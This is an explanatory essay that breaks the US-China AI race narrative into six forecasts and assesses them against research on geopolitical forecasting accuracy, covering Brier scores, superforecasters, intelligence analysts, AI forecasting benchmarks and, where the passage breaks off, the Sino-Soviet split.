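# How reliable are the geopolitical forecasts behind claims of a US-China AI race?

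## What do AI race narratives predict, and how is a forecast scored?

According to the artificial intelligence (AI) race narrative, the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI capability first, and the winner will gain lasting dominance. In many versions, the finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. American officials have used the narrative to justify limits on chip sales to China and, more recently, to argue against regulating American AI companies.

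Short official statements of the race narrative are easy to find. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the bipartisan National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, part of the commission's 2021 final report, they wrote that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." Three senior advisers to President Trump made a similar claim in the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," they wrote, and will gain broad economic and military benefits. Trump himself told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins," as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

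These statements read like descriptions of the present, but most of what matters in them for policy is about the future and is therefore a forecast.

### Six forecasts in one story

The narrative contains at least six separate forecasts, race claims 1 to 6:

1. China will match or pass the United States in AI technology.
2. Beijing is racing to build AGI.
3. The rivalry between the two countries will last, and it rules out agreement on AI.
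4. Other countries will sort into an American camp and a Chinese one.
5. Whoever reaches decisive AI first will gain lasting dominance.
6. A particular policy, such as chip export controls or lighter regulation, will decide the result.

Critics of the narrative have divided it into similar claims. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, control of it gives a decisive advantage, national security depends on who holds that advantage, and some other actor is racing or soon will. Claim 5 covers the second assumption, and claim 2 covers the fourth. The first is more a forecast about technology than about geopolitics, but claims 2 and 5 depend on it, so any doubt about when AGI will arrive also applies to them.

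### What would count for or against each claim

Claim 1 is the easiest to check once someone chooses a measure. The usual one is the capability gap, or how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, most often given in months but sometimes in percentages. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Scores bunch together as a test nears its ceiling, so two developers can be two points apart while one is half a year behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI the way analysts count planes or missiles. A forecast that can be scored could be that, before the end of 2030, a Chinese developer's publicly available model will hold first place on a named independent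 ranking for three months in a row. A gap that held steady or widened until then would count against the claim.

Claim 2 is harder to score because it is about motive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country races to AGI when its main aim in frontier AI is to get there before anyone else. Outsiders can't observe that aim directly, but they can check whether Beijing concentrates computing power in one national project, names AGI as the target in its budgets, and drops rules that slow its leading laboratories. Heavy spending on factory and government applications, with regulation left in place, would suggest that it isn't racing. Schmidt and Work warned that China hoped to take first place in AI within ten years, but a country could have that ambition and care little about AGI. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." Because of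 the word "yet," almost no later evidence could contradict that judgment, so it needs a date as much as the claim that China is racing does.

Claim 3 joins two forecasts that deserve different odds. *Strategic Rivalries*, an article from the US Army War College, uses a definition in which rivals see their relationship as more adversarial than cooperative, can challenge each other, and have recurring disputes that could turn military. The United States and China fit it today. Such rivalries can last a very long time. Political scientists who catalogue them date the one between Austria and France from 1494 to 1918, so "the rivalry will last another ten years" is a fairly safe forecast. "It rules out agreement" is a much stronger claim, and in its strict form it has already failed, because in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents pledged to keep human control over the decision to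 use nuclear weapons. Patricia Kim, one of the scholars in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, cautions that implementation and verification will matter far more than the pledge. Even the NSCAI combined its call to win with a recommendation for regular high-level talks with China on technology. The narrower question of whether the two governments will sign a limit on frontier AI, with some means of verifying it, by a stated date remains open.

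To test claim 4, an observer could name thirty countries in advance and check in 2030 how many buy chips and models from one side only. Governments that banned one side's products and adopted the other's would count for the claim, and countries still buying from both would count against it. The claim usually comes without such a list, and it is often hard to tell from a wish. The Action Plan aims to "ensure our allies are building on American technology," which is a policy goal, but it doesn't estimate how many allies will do so.

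Claim 5 is the vaguest of the six. In its strongest form, the winner gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. The Action Plan's version is far weaker, since a country could set standards and reap benefits while its rival does nearly as well. No event could count against Trump's version if the country that comes out on top is by definition the one that won AI. The Action Plan's comparison with the space race doesn't clarify the claim much, because the Soviet Union remained a nuclear superpower for another two decades after Americans landed on the moon in 1969. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a clearly defined end state, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race.

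The serious argument for claim 5 is that if AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, a lead of a few months might grow until no rival could close it. Rendall and colleagues cite opposing views. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligent system's attempt to disarm a nuclear rival, and others expect espionage to erase any lead. Forecasters can't settle this by observation unless they agree on when someone has reached AGI, and they don't. A few writers hold that AGI already exists. If they are right, someone has reached it first without dominating the world, though most proponents would reply that this is not the AI they meant. Claim 5 is best put as a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. For example, given that a named panel agrees one country has reached AGI, will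 that country's lead on a named measure be at least as large five years later? If the panel never agrees, nobody scores the question.

Claim 6 is hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the chip export controls of October 2022. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, defended the controls as a way to keep as large a lead as possible over China. Ryan Hass, a China specialist in the same Brookings collection, argues that they have not slowed China and have spurred its campaign for self-reliance. He concedes to critics that the campaign began before the controls, but says it has since grown in scale and speed. Without a comparison, the same facts are consistent with both views. The case for deregulation has a similar gap. Abiri finds three premises in it: that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that safety rules slow companies down appreciably,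 and that the extra speed improves national security on balance. He rejects all three, but much of the research he relies on for the second concerns environmental regulation and may not apply to AI.

A forecaster can still give two conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a gap of more than twelve months in 2030 if the controls stay and the chance if they go. Only one of these can be scored, because only one of the conditions will occur. Replacing "decides" with a number of months would also help.

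### Why the whole is less certain than its parts

Suppose someone generously gives an 80 percent probability to each of claims 1 to 5, which are about the world rather than policy. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Adding claim 6 at the same probability lowers it to about 26 percent.

The five claims are surely not independent, so the chance that all of them come true could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent. It would be 80 percent if the claims all came true together or all failed together, and it can't be higher because a bundle is never more likely than its least likely claim. It would be zero if the claims' 20 percent chances of failing never overlapped, because exactly one of the five would then always fail.

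The probability that all the claims are true could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent, depending on how they are related. Claims 2 and 3 support each other, since a Chinese government determined to reach AGI first would be less inclined to sign limits. Claims 1 and 5 are in tension, because a follower closes the distance to a leader in claim 1, while the leader becomes impossible to catch in claim 5. A proponent can coherently hold both by assuming that leads are short before AGI and permanent after it, but that assumption has its own probability. Someone who gives claim 1 an 80 percent chance, and claim 5 a 50 percent chance if claim 1 is true, must accept a 40 percent chance that both are true.

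People tend to adjust in the opposite direction, finding a more detailed story more believable. In July 1982, 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, took part in an experiment. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires an invasion as well as the suspension. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47 percent for the two together and 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. The race narrative is built the same way, with each claim supplying a motive for the next.

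A defender of racing could answer that the policy doesn't need all of these claims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A country that races alone gets 4, two countries that both hold back get 3 each, two that both race get 2 each, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. With these payoffs, racing is the better move even if Beijing has no interest in AGI, so the argument doesn't need claim 2. But the 4 and the 0 come from claim 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the order, because they think racing itself raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI. If shared restraint is worth more than racing alone, the best move depends on what the other side does, and much of the case for racing then depends on the forecast of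 Beijing's intentions.

### How to score a forecast

The standard scoring tool is the Brier score. For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. A 90 percent forecast scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, if it doesn't. Someone who says 50 percent on every question always gets 0.25. Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete by giving probabilities for future events, average each person's scores over many questions.

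Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event's true chance is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. So an analyst who believes a claim is 80 percent likely should expect a score of 0.16 for saying so, and a worse score of 0.20 for saying 100 percent.

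Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, because a single 90 percent forecast that fails could be overconfidence or the one failure in ten that a good forecaster should expect. The race narrative as a whole will produce at most one outcome, possibly decades from now, so the only practical way to test the people who advance it is to collect their forecasts on many smaller questions with set dates.

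Most expert statements about the race can't be scored even that way, because they use words instead of numerical probabilities. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* gave China "a reasonable chance" of displacing the United States within ten years as the main home of AI innovation, which leaves the question open until about 2031. The forecast's score will depend on the probability a reader assigns to "reasonable chance". If China has not overtaken the United States by then, a reading of 30 percent scores 0.09 and a reading of 60 percent scores 0.36. If it has, the scores are 0.49 and 0.16.

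Reassuring forecasts have the same defect. In *AI and Geopolitics*, a RAND Corporation publication, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) reported a consensus among the experts they consulted that China was "highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI." The forecast had no date and no test for what counts as major. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model despite American restrictions on the technology it could buy. If R1 was a major new advance, and "highly unlikely" meant 5 percent, the experts' score is 0.90, close to the worst possible. But R1 does not count against their forecast if it was a skillful refinement of other people's breakthroughs, which the experts thought China was good at.

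### Great-power alignment and the strength of "no change"

A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. One comparison is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Another is the no-change forecast, which predicts that things stay as they are. Claims 3 and 4 are forecasts about great-power alignment, meaning which major states cooperate with, oppose or keep their distance from one another. Both comparisons matter a great deal for these claims because alignment rarely shifts.

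The best rough figures come from military alliances. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) puts the chance that a given alliance would disappear within five years at almost one third before the Second World War and at about 5 percent after it. Imagine 100 alliances over five years, and a forecaster who gives every one of them the same chance of ending. The average Brier scores come out like this:

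| Chance of ending given to every alliance | If 5 end (postwar rate) | If 33 end (prewar rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent (no change) | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 5 percent | 0.048 | 0.30 |
| 33 percent | 0.13 | 0.22 |

At the postwar rate, a forecaster who never expects an alliance to end scores 0.05, and one who sees danger everywhere does more than twice as badly. To beat 0.05 by a clear margin, an analyst has to know which alliances are in trouble. Suppose she gives a 40 percent chance of ending to each of ten alliances, four of which end, and 1 percent to each of the other ninety, one of which ends. That would be impressive analysis, and it would score 0.034.

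The same arithmetic makes complacent forecasts look better than they are. The no-change forecaster missed all five endings, and the Brier score gives each of them the same weight as the survival of a minor pact, even though one of them might have reshaped the world.

*Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of research on networks of friendly and hostile ties, suggests that the stability comes partly from reputation, because states carry forward the record of past cooperation and conflict. Ties also stabilize one another. Three states that are all friends form a balanced triangle, as do two friends with a common enemy, and balanced triangles have lasted longer than unbalanced ones, especially since the Second World War.

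This bears directly on claim 4. A country on good terms with both Washington and Beijing is in a triangle with two friendly ties and one hostile one, the least stable kind. But unbalanced triangles show little systematic tendency to break up or become balanced. The evidence therefore supports little beyond the claim that such a country's ties are fragile, and it doesn't show that the country must eventually choose a side.

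The weight given to "no change" should also depend on which period an analyst takes as the model. *Detecting Structural Changes in Longitudinal Network Data* (2018) treats 1816 to 1938 as an era of shifting alliances among the major powers. The 5 percent figure comes from later decades dominated by two superpowers and then one. If the coming decades look more like the nineteenth century, with several strong states and no settled blocs, the rate from the earlier era is the better guide. Formal alliances are also an imperfect measure of alignment. A treaty can stay in force after its members are no longer friendly, and China hardly appears in alliance data because its only defense treaty is with North Korea.

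A forecast of "no change" is much easier to beat over a generation than over a year. An alliance with a 5 percent chance of ending every five years has about a 23 percent chance of ending within 25 years. If the five-year chance is one third, the 25-year chance is about 87 percent. The race narrative is about lasting dominance and rivalry, so its horizon is closer to a generation than to a year.

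## How accurate are geopolitical forecasts, and how fast does accuracy fall with time?

Claims of a US-China AI race are about the coming decades, but almost all the evidence on how well people forecast world politics comes from questions that closed within five years, and the best evidence comes from questions that closed within a few months. One small study has followed forecasts for 25 years, and it is the most relevant to the race claims.

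### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock published the first large study of the subject in 2005 as the book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked specialists for the probabilities of political and economic events, most of them one, three or five years away. Some events fell inside their fields and some outside, so he could see how much specialist knowledge added to a good general education. He also compared the specialists' accuracy with that of simple statistical rules, such as predicting the base rate every time.

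Specialists struggled to forecast events in their own fields better than outsiders did. They also had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. As a group they were persistently overconfident.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the popular claim that Tetlock found experts predict no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, and they blame it on reviewers eager to expose false expertise. A chimpanzee whose darts landed at random on a scale from 0 to 100 percent would average a Brier score of 0.33 on yes/no questions (lower is better). On postwar alliances, the no-change forecast scored 0.05. An expert who scored 0.08 there would do much better than the chimpanzee but worse than the no-change forecast, which requires no knowledge of any particular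 alliance.

In Tetlock's book, forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, at a rate that varied with the region, the period and the kind of event. The book had no data on forecasts longer than five years, so it can't show that such forecasts are futile. Tetlock also did not find that experts know nothing, so his work is not grounds for dismissing every prediction about China. His results do justify asking whether a China specialist's forecast beats the base rate, and whether a well-read outsider would have made the same forecast.

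### Hard questions a few months ahead

Tetlock's experts worked without training, practice with probabilities or prompt feedback on their mistakes, all of which help people judge uncertainty. In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting tournament that provided all three. Five research teams submitted daily probabilities on the same questions. After two years, the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

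*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years of the project. Most questions (227) had a yes/no answer, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by September 30, 2011. Another 45 offered several possible answers, such as who would win Taiwan's 2012 presidential election.

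The other 72 were conditional forecasts, the format that race claim 6 needs. For one question, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test before March 2014, both if a UN committee lengthened its sanctions list and if the committee did not.

IARPA wanted hard questions, so it avoided events it considered less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent likely. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average and 549 days at most, and forecasters could revise their answers whenever they liked. The tournament therefore mostly tested how well people follow a developing story over a few months.

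The volunteers did well at that range. On average they were 65.4 percent sure of the answer they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3 percent of the time. In the last week of a question, their average Brier score was 0.14, close to the 0.13 that meteorologists had scored in an older study of next-day rain forecasts. This comparison somewhat overstates the volunteers' skill, because by a question's final week the news has often partly revealed the answer.

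The volunteers were less reliable when they claimed certainty. They said they were 100 percent sure in 7.8 percent of forecasts, and those forecasts came true only 84 percent of the time. Forecasts made with 95 percent confidence came true 90 percent of the time. Extremely confident forecasts were least reliable soon after a question opened. Officials usually state the race claims with no doubt at all, and those claims concern events much further off than any in the tournament.

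The researchers also randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave some of them an hour of training. They taught these volunteers to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions, use statistical models where they fit, and beware of overconfidence.

| Group | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
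| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mainly by lowering forecasters' confidence, while teamwork helped mainly by raising their accuracy. An hour of training halved overconfidence for most of a year. Trained teams got only about three more questions right in every hundred than untrained people working alone. Volunteers who rated themselves expert on a question did little better than those who did not, and a second or third year of practice did not improve calibration.

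*The knowability of the future* examined a much larger sample, about a million resolved contracts from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The contracts ran from hours to years, and their prices also matched the outcomes closely overall. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, a news report on what appears to be the same research, adds that some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Good average calibration is therefore weak support for the price on any particular question about war or great-power politics.

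### Did superforecasters beat the spies by 30 percent?

The tournament is also the source of the often-repeated statistic that superforecasters, people picked for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, beat intelligence analysts by about 30 percent. David Ignatius made the figure public in a 2013 *Washington Post* column, citing an unnamed participant in the project. He wrote that the best forecasters had outdone the average analyst by that margin, even though the analysts could read secret intelligence.

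The evidence that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts is much weaker than the claim's fame suggests. The Good Judgment Project won its forecasting tournament against other research teams. The closest published comparison with analysts used a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded on a classified network. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed that comparison in 2022 and found that the analysts had lost to the project's best formula for combining many volunteers' forecasts. When the project's volunteers traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts had in theirs. Much of the gap may therefore come from the method of combining forecasts. The comparison never matched individual superforecasters against individual analysts.

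This number is also easily confused with a better-supported one. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25 to 40 percent, and the gain from training at 8 to 12 percent, both over short ranges. Those gains are relative to other forecasters, and the advantage over subject experts may be smaller. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for instance, superforecasters and subject experts did equally well on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

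The meaning of a percentage improvement in Brier scores also depends on the questions. Cutting a score from 0.20 to 0.14 is a 30 percent improvement, and so is cutting it from 0.05 to 0.035, but on rare events the second change could come from one or two lucky forecasts.

The evidence suggests that careful amateurs with public information can forecast well over a few months, and that access to secret information doesn't guarantee a better forecast. But nobody has shown that a superforecaster's estimate of China's position in 2040 deserves more weight than an intelligence agency's.

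### How accurate were Canada's intelligence analysts?

Intelligence agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their own forecasts. Alan Barnes did so while running the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the government. He had his analysts assign a probability to each verbal forecast, so that "very unlikely" meant 1 in 10 and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. These numbers appeared only in internal drafts, not in the finished reports.

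Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts had made between March 2005 and December 2011. In 94 percent of cases the forecast lay on the correct side of 50 percent. The average Brier score was 0.074, which they split into parts with a standard formula:

average Brier score = *o*(1 − *o*) − *D* + *C*

Here *o* is the share of forecast events that happened, so the first term measures how uncertain the whole set was. *D* is discrimination, the forecasters' ability to tell events that would happen from those that would not, and *C* is calibration error. For the Canadian analysts the sum is 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074. Their discrimination removed about 76 percent of the uncertainty, compared with about 20 percent for the best forecasters in Tetlock's book.

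The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that moving every 75 percent forecast to 90, every 90 to 100, and the low forecasts down in the same way would have cut the average calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Underconfidence was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think that analysts learn to hedge because they must defend their judgments to skeptical managers and ministers. Commentators on the AI race face little of that pressure, so they may not be underconfident too.

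David Mandel warned in Policy Options against quick explanations of why the analysts outscored Tetlock's experts, because the two studies differ in many ways. The Canadian forecasts covered one division's regions and looked ahead a year at most, so they contain little or nothing about relations among the great powers. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the forecasts with numbers attached because they were too vague to score. When they counted these as partly right or as coin tosses, the average score worsened to 0.090, which is still good.

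A bigger gap in the published analysis is that it gives no score for a no-change forecast. In one sample forecast, two unnamed countries are very unlikely to launch an offensive war within six months. In another, distrust is almost certain to keep a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. Both predict little change, but if nothing changes, the war counts as an event that did not happen and the continued distance between the partners counts as one that did. A set of such forecasts could therefore show high uncertainty and excellent discrimination even if almost nothing had changed, so the 94 percent figure does not show how often the analysts saw a change coming.

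Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and again found high accuracy and significant underconfidence, whether or not the analysts had stated probabilities as numbers. They also found that accuracy fell substantially when readers interpreted verbal probability terms for themselves. A minister may therefore come away with a poor forecast even when the analyst did well, as might readers of the NSCAI's "reasonable chance."

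### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

Alongside his main project, Tetlock asked some forecasters to look 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 he and his co-authors could score the answers. They had picked subjects that change slowly, because specialists could not fairly be expected to name the American president 25 years in advance. In 1988 they asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to openly declare itself a nuclear power. In 1997 they asked 34 people much the same question, plus 40 about whether a country would lose territory to a secession or whether a border would move. They counted people as specialists if the subject was central to their professional work.

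The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate forecaster is an imaginary person with an unfair advantage, who knows exactly how many changes will occur over each period but not where.

| Forecaster | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | .10 | .13 | .23 | .02 | .10 | .12 |
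| Base rate, known in hindsight | .09 | .11 | .17 | .02 | .09 | .10 |
| Non-specialists | .06 | .07 | .15 | .03 | .06 | .08 |
| Specialists | .06 | .07 | .15 | .02 | .03 | .05 |

The forecasters beat the no-change rule on borders and secession at every time horizon, which is evidence against the view that long-range political forecasting is hopeless. But the specialists did no better than the other forecasters, who were also highly educated.

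The forecasters' error more than doubled between 5 and 25 years, partly because there were more border changes to predict. Borders changed in 10 percent of cases within 5 years and in 23 percent within 25. Comparing the forecasters with the base-rate rule, which uses the rate of change but no knowledge of particular countries, allows for this. Their error was about a third lower than the rule's at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth lower at 25.

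When a border moved or a region seceded, specialists had on average given that change a probability of 28 percent in 5-year forecasts and 37 percent in both 10-year and 25-year forecasts. When nothing happened, they had given 3, 6 and 14 percent. So they knew which places were riskier, but they typically rated the changes that occurred as unlikely. The study's counts of right and wrong forecasts imply that specialists gave only about a third of the changes a probability above 50 percent.

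Nuclear forecasts were much better. For countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers, specialists had given probabilities of 58, 62 and 72 percent at the three distances, and non-specialists 38, 44 and 52 percent. Specialists gave more than 50 percent to about two thirds of the declarations that happened. When they called a declaration more likely than not, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, against 45 percent for non-specialists.

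Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind a bomb is better understood than the politics behind a border change. A forecaster could do well by asking whether a country had an active weapons program, whether it felt its existence was under threat, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it from building a bomb. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested the next year, and North Korea tested in 2006.

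The race claims include both kinds of question. Claim 1, on the capability gap, resembles the nuclear questions in one respect, because outsiders can track chips, computing power and published models. But it lacks the settled engineering knowledge that let a specialist in 1997 know what a country needed for a bomb. Claims 3 and 4, on lasting rivalry and on which camp countries will join, look more like the border questions, on which specialists did no better than informed generalists. This is only an analogy, because no forecaster in the study answered a question about alignment itself.

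#### Alarm about bombs, complacency about borders

Averaged over all the questions, forecasters put the risk of new nuclear powers about 2 percentage points too high and the risk of border changes about 2 points too low. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that made their own expertise important. But specialists exaggerated the nuclear risk less than everyone else did and, if anything, underestimated the risk of border changes.

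Forecasters also found it hard to let risk build up over time. If an event has a chance *f* of happening in one period, and the chance stays the same in each, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵀ*

A constant 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war comes to 63 percent over a century. Similarly, if the risk is constant, a person who gives a border change a 10 percent chance in 5 years should give it 19 percent in 10 years and 41 percent in 25. Most people who started at 10 percent or more raised their estimates for longer periods, but by less than this calculation requires. Nuclear specialists came closest to the calculated increases and were also the most accurate group.

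An analyst who makes this mistake about US-China relations will assume that because the yearly chance of rupture, or of accommodation, is small, the chance over a generation is small too. The formula can also give the wrong answer when the yearly chance changes, as it may if the rivalry intensifies or eases.

#### How far to trust the study

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. Only 4 nuclear specialists took part in 1988, and only 11 nuclear specialists and 9 border specialists in 1997. Participants had about a minute per country. The scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3 percent had to answer 0, and 65 percent of all answers were 0. The researchers also chose the questions by hand, looking for ones that were neither trivial nor impossible.

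Few separate events lie behind the scores. The nuclear result depends on India, Pakistan and North Korea, with Pakistan and North Korea counted in both the 1988 and the 1997 rounds. The nine border changes all happened in northeast Africa, the former Soviet Union or the former Yugoslavia. Someone with a sound view of those three regions in 1997 would have looked brilliant. Someone who expected trouble in East Asia would not, since the questions on China's borders and on Taiwan all resolved as no change. (Scoring the clashes between China and India as a border change, as some critics would, raises the 25-year error from .15 to .17.)

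Tetlock and colleagues accept that their choice of questions favored the forecasters. They have a stronger answer to the objection that the results reflect luck in a quiet period of history. Nuclear specialists kept their advantage when the analysis covered only countries that acquired nuclear weapons, and also when it assumed, contrary to fact, that Iran had done so.

But changing history in another way reversed the result. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years, against 13 percent from the other forecasters. Nobody did, so the specialists had better Brier scores. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73. Over 25 years without a catastrophe, forecasters who play down catastrophes score well whether or not they judged the risk correctly. Race claim 5 is about an event that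 would happen at most once, so a forecaster who has dismissed it for 25 years will have an excellent score as long as it hasn't happened.

In the same forecasts, people who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher odds of nuclear war, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for forecasts 10 years ahead to 0.77 for those 100 years ahead. Where there is little feedback, long-range forecasts tend to reflect the forecaster's worldview. Two analysts who disagree about whether AI will give one country lasting dominance may know the same facts and differ mainly in how stable they think the world is.

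### Can AI systems forecast better?

In 2026 the best AI systems matched superforecasters on the main public test, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters had clearly beaten every model. The test uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have read the outcome during training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent, come from regularly updated data.

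The gap between language models and superforecasters has since closed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. By October 2025 the gap was 0.017, and the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected parity in November 2026 by simply extending the trend, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Parity came a few months before November 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which call for more judgment about one-off events.

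Superforecasters last answered the test's questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions, and it says this estimate becomes less reliable with time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects strongly that the models are being compared with human performance at a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound as far as it goes. The institute planned a new human round for the autumn of 2026.

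A live contest avoids the problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters for the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily produce. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on political questions, now considers them close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), though he works with a company that builds such systems.

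Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 human and machine entrants on ForecastBench had reliably improved on the market price that the test gave them. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system that searches the news and reconciles several forecasts of the same event, was less accurate than the market consensus on a set of hard questions, but an average of the two was more accurate than the consensus alone.

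None of this evidence yet covers the time spans that matter for the race claims. Questions from 1997 can't fairly test AI systems, because their training data includes the outcomes, such as Pakistan's 1998 nuclear test. Even for recent events, *AI forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting claims of parity based on questions already resolved, because information about the outcomes leaks in. ForecastBench asks for forecasts up to 10 years ahead on its data questions, but the three-year forecasts from its first round can't be scored until 2027, and the ten-year ones until 2034.

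## Did American analysts foresee the Sino-Soviet split?

The scored forecasts described so far hardly cover whether two great powers will stay on the same side. The best-documented forecasts of that kind date from the 1950s, when American intelligence agencies assessed almost every year whether China and the Soviet Union would remain allies. The two governments had signed a 30-year treaty in February 1950. Their split was public by 1963, and their soldiers killed each other in border clashes in the spring of 1969.

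A minority of CIA analysts foresaw the split years ahead, according to *The CIA and Double Demonology* (1998) by Harold Ford, a CIA officer who reviewed the files and questioned former colleagues. Ford had also drafted one of the National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the formal joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies, many of which are now declassified. By his account, the NIEs did not adopt the minority's view until December 1960, five months after Moscow had ordered its experts out of China.

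### What Moscow and Beijing were quarrelling about

The Chinese Communists had grievances against Moscow long before their alliance. Tsarist Russia had taken more than 500,000 square miles that China claimed. In the 1920s Moscow pushed the young Chinese party into disastrous urban uprisings, and Stalin later gave far more military aid to the party's enemy, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, than to Mao Zedong's forces.

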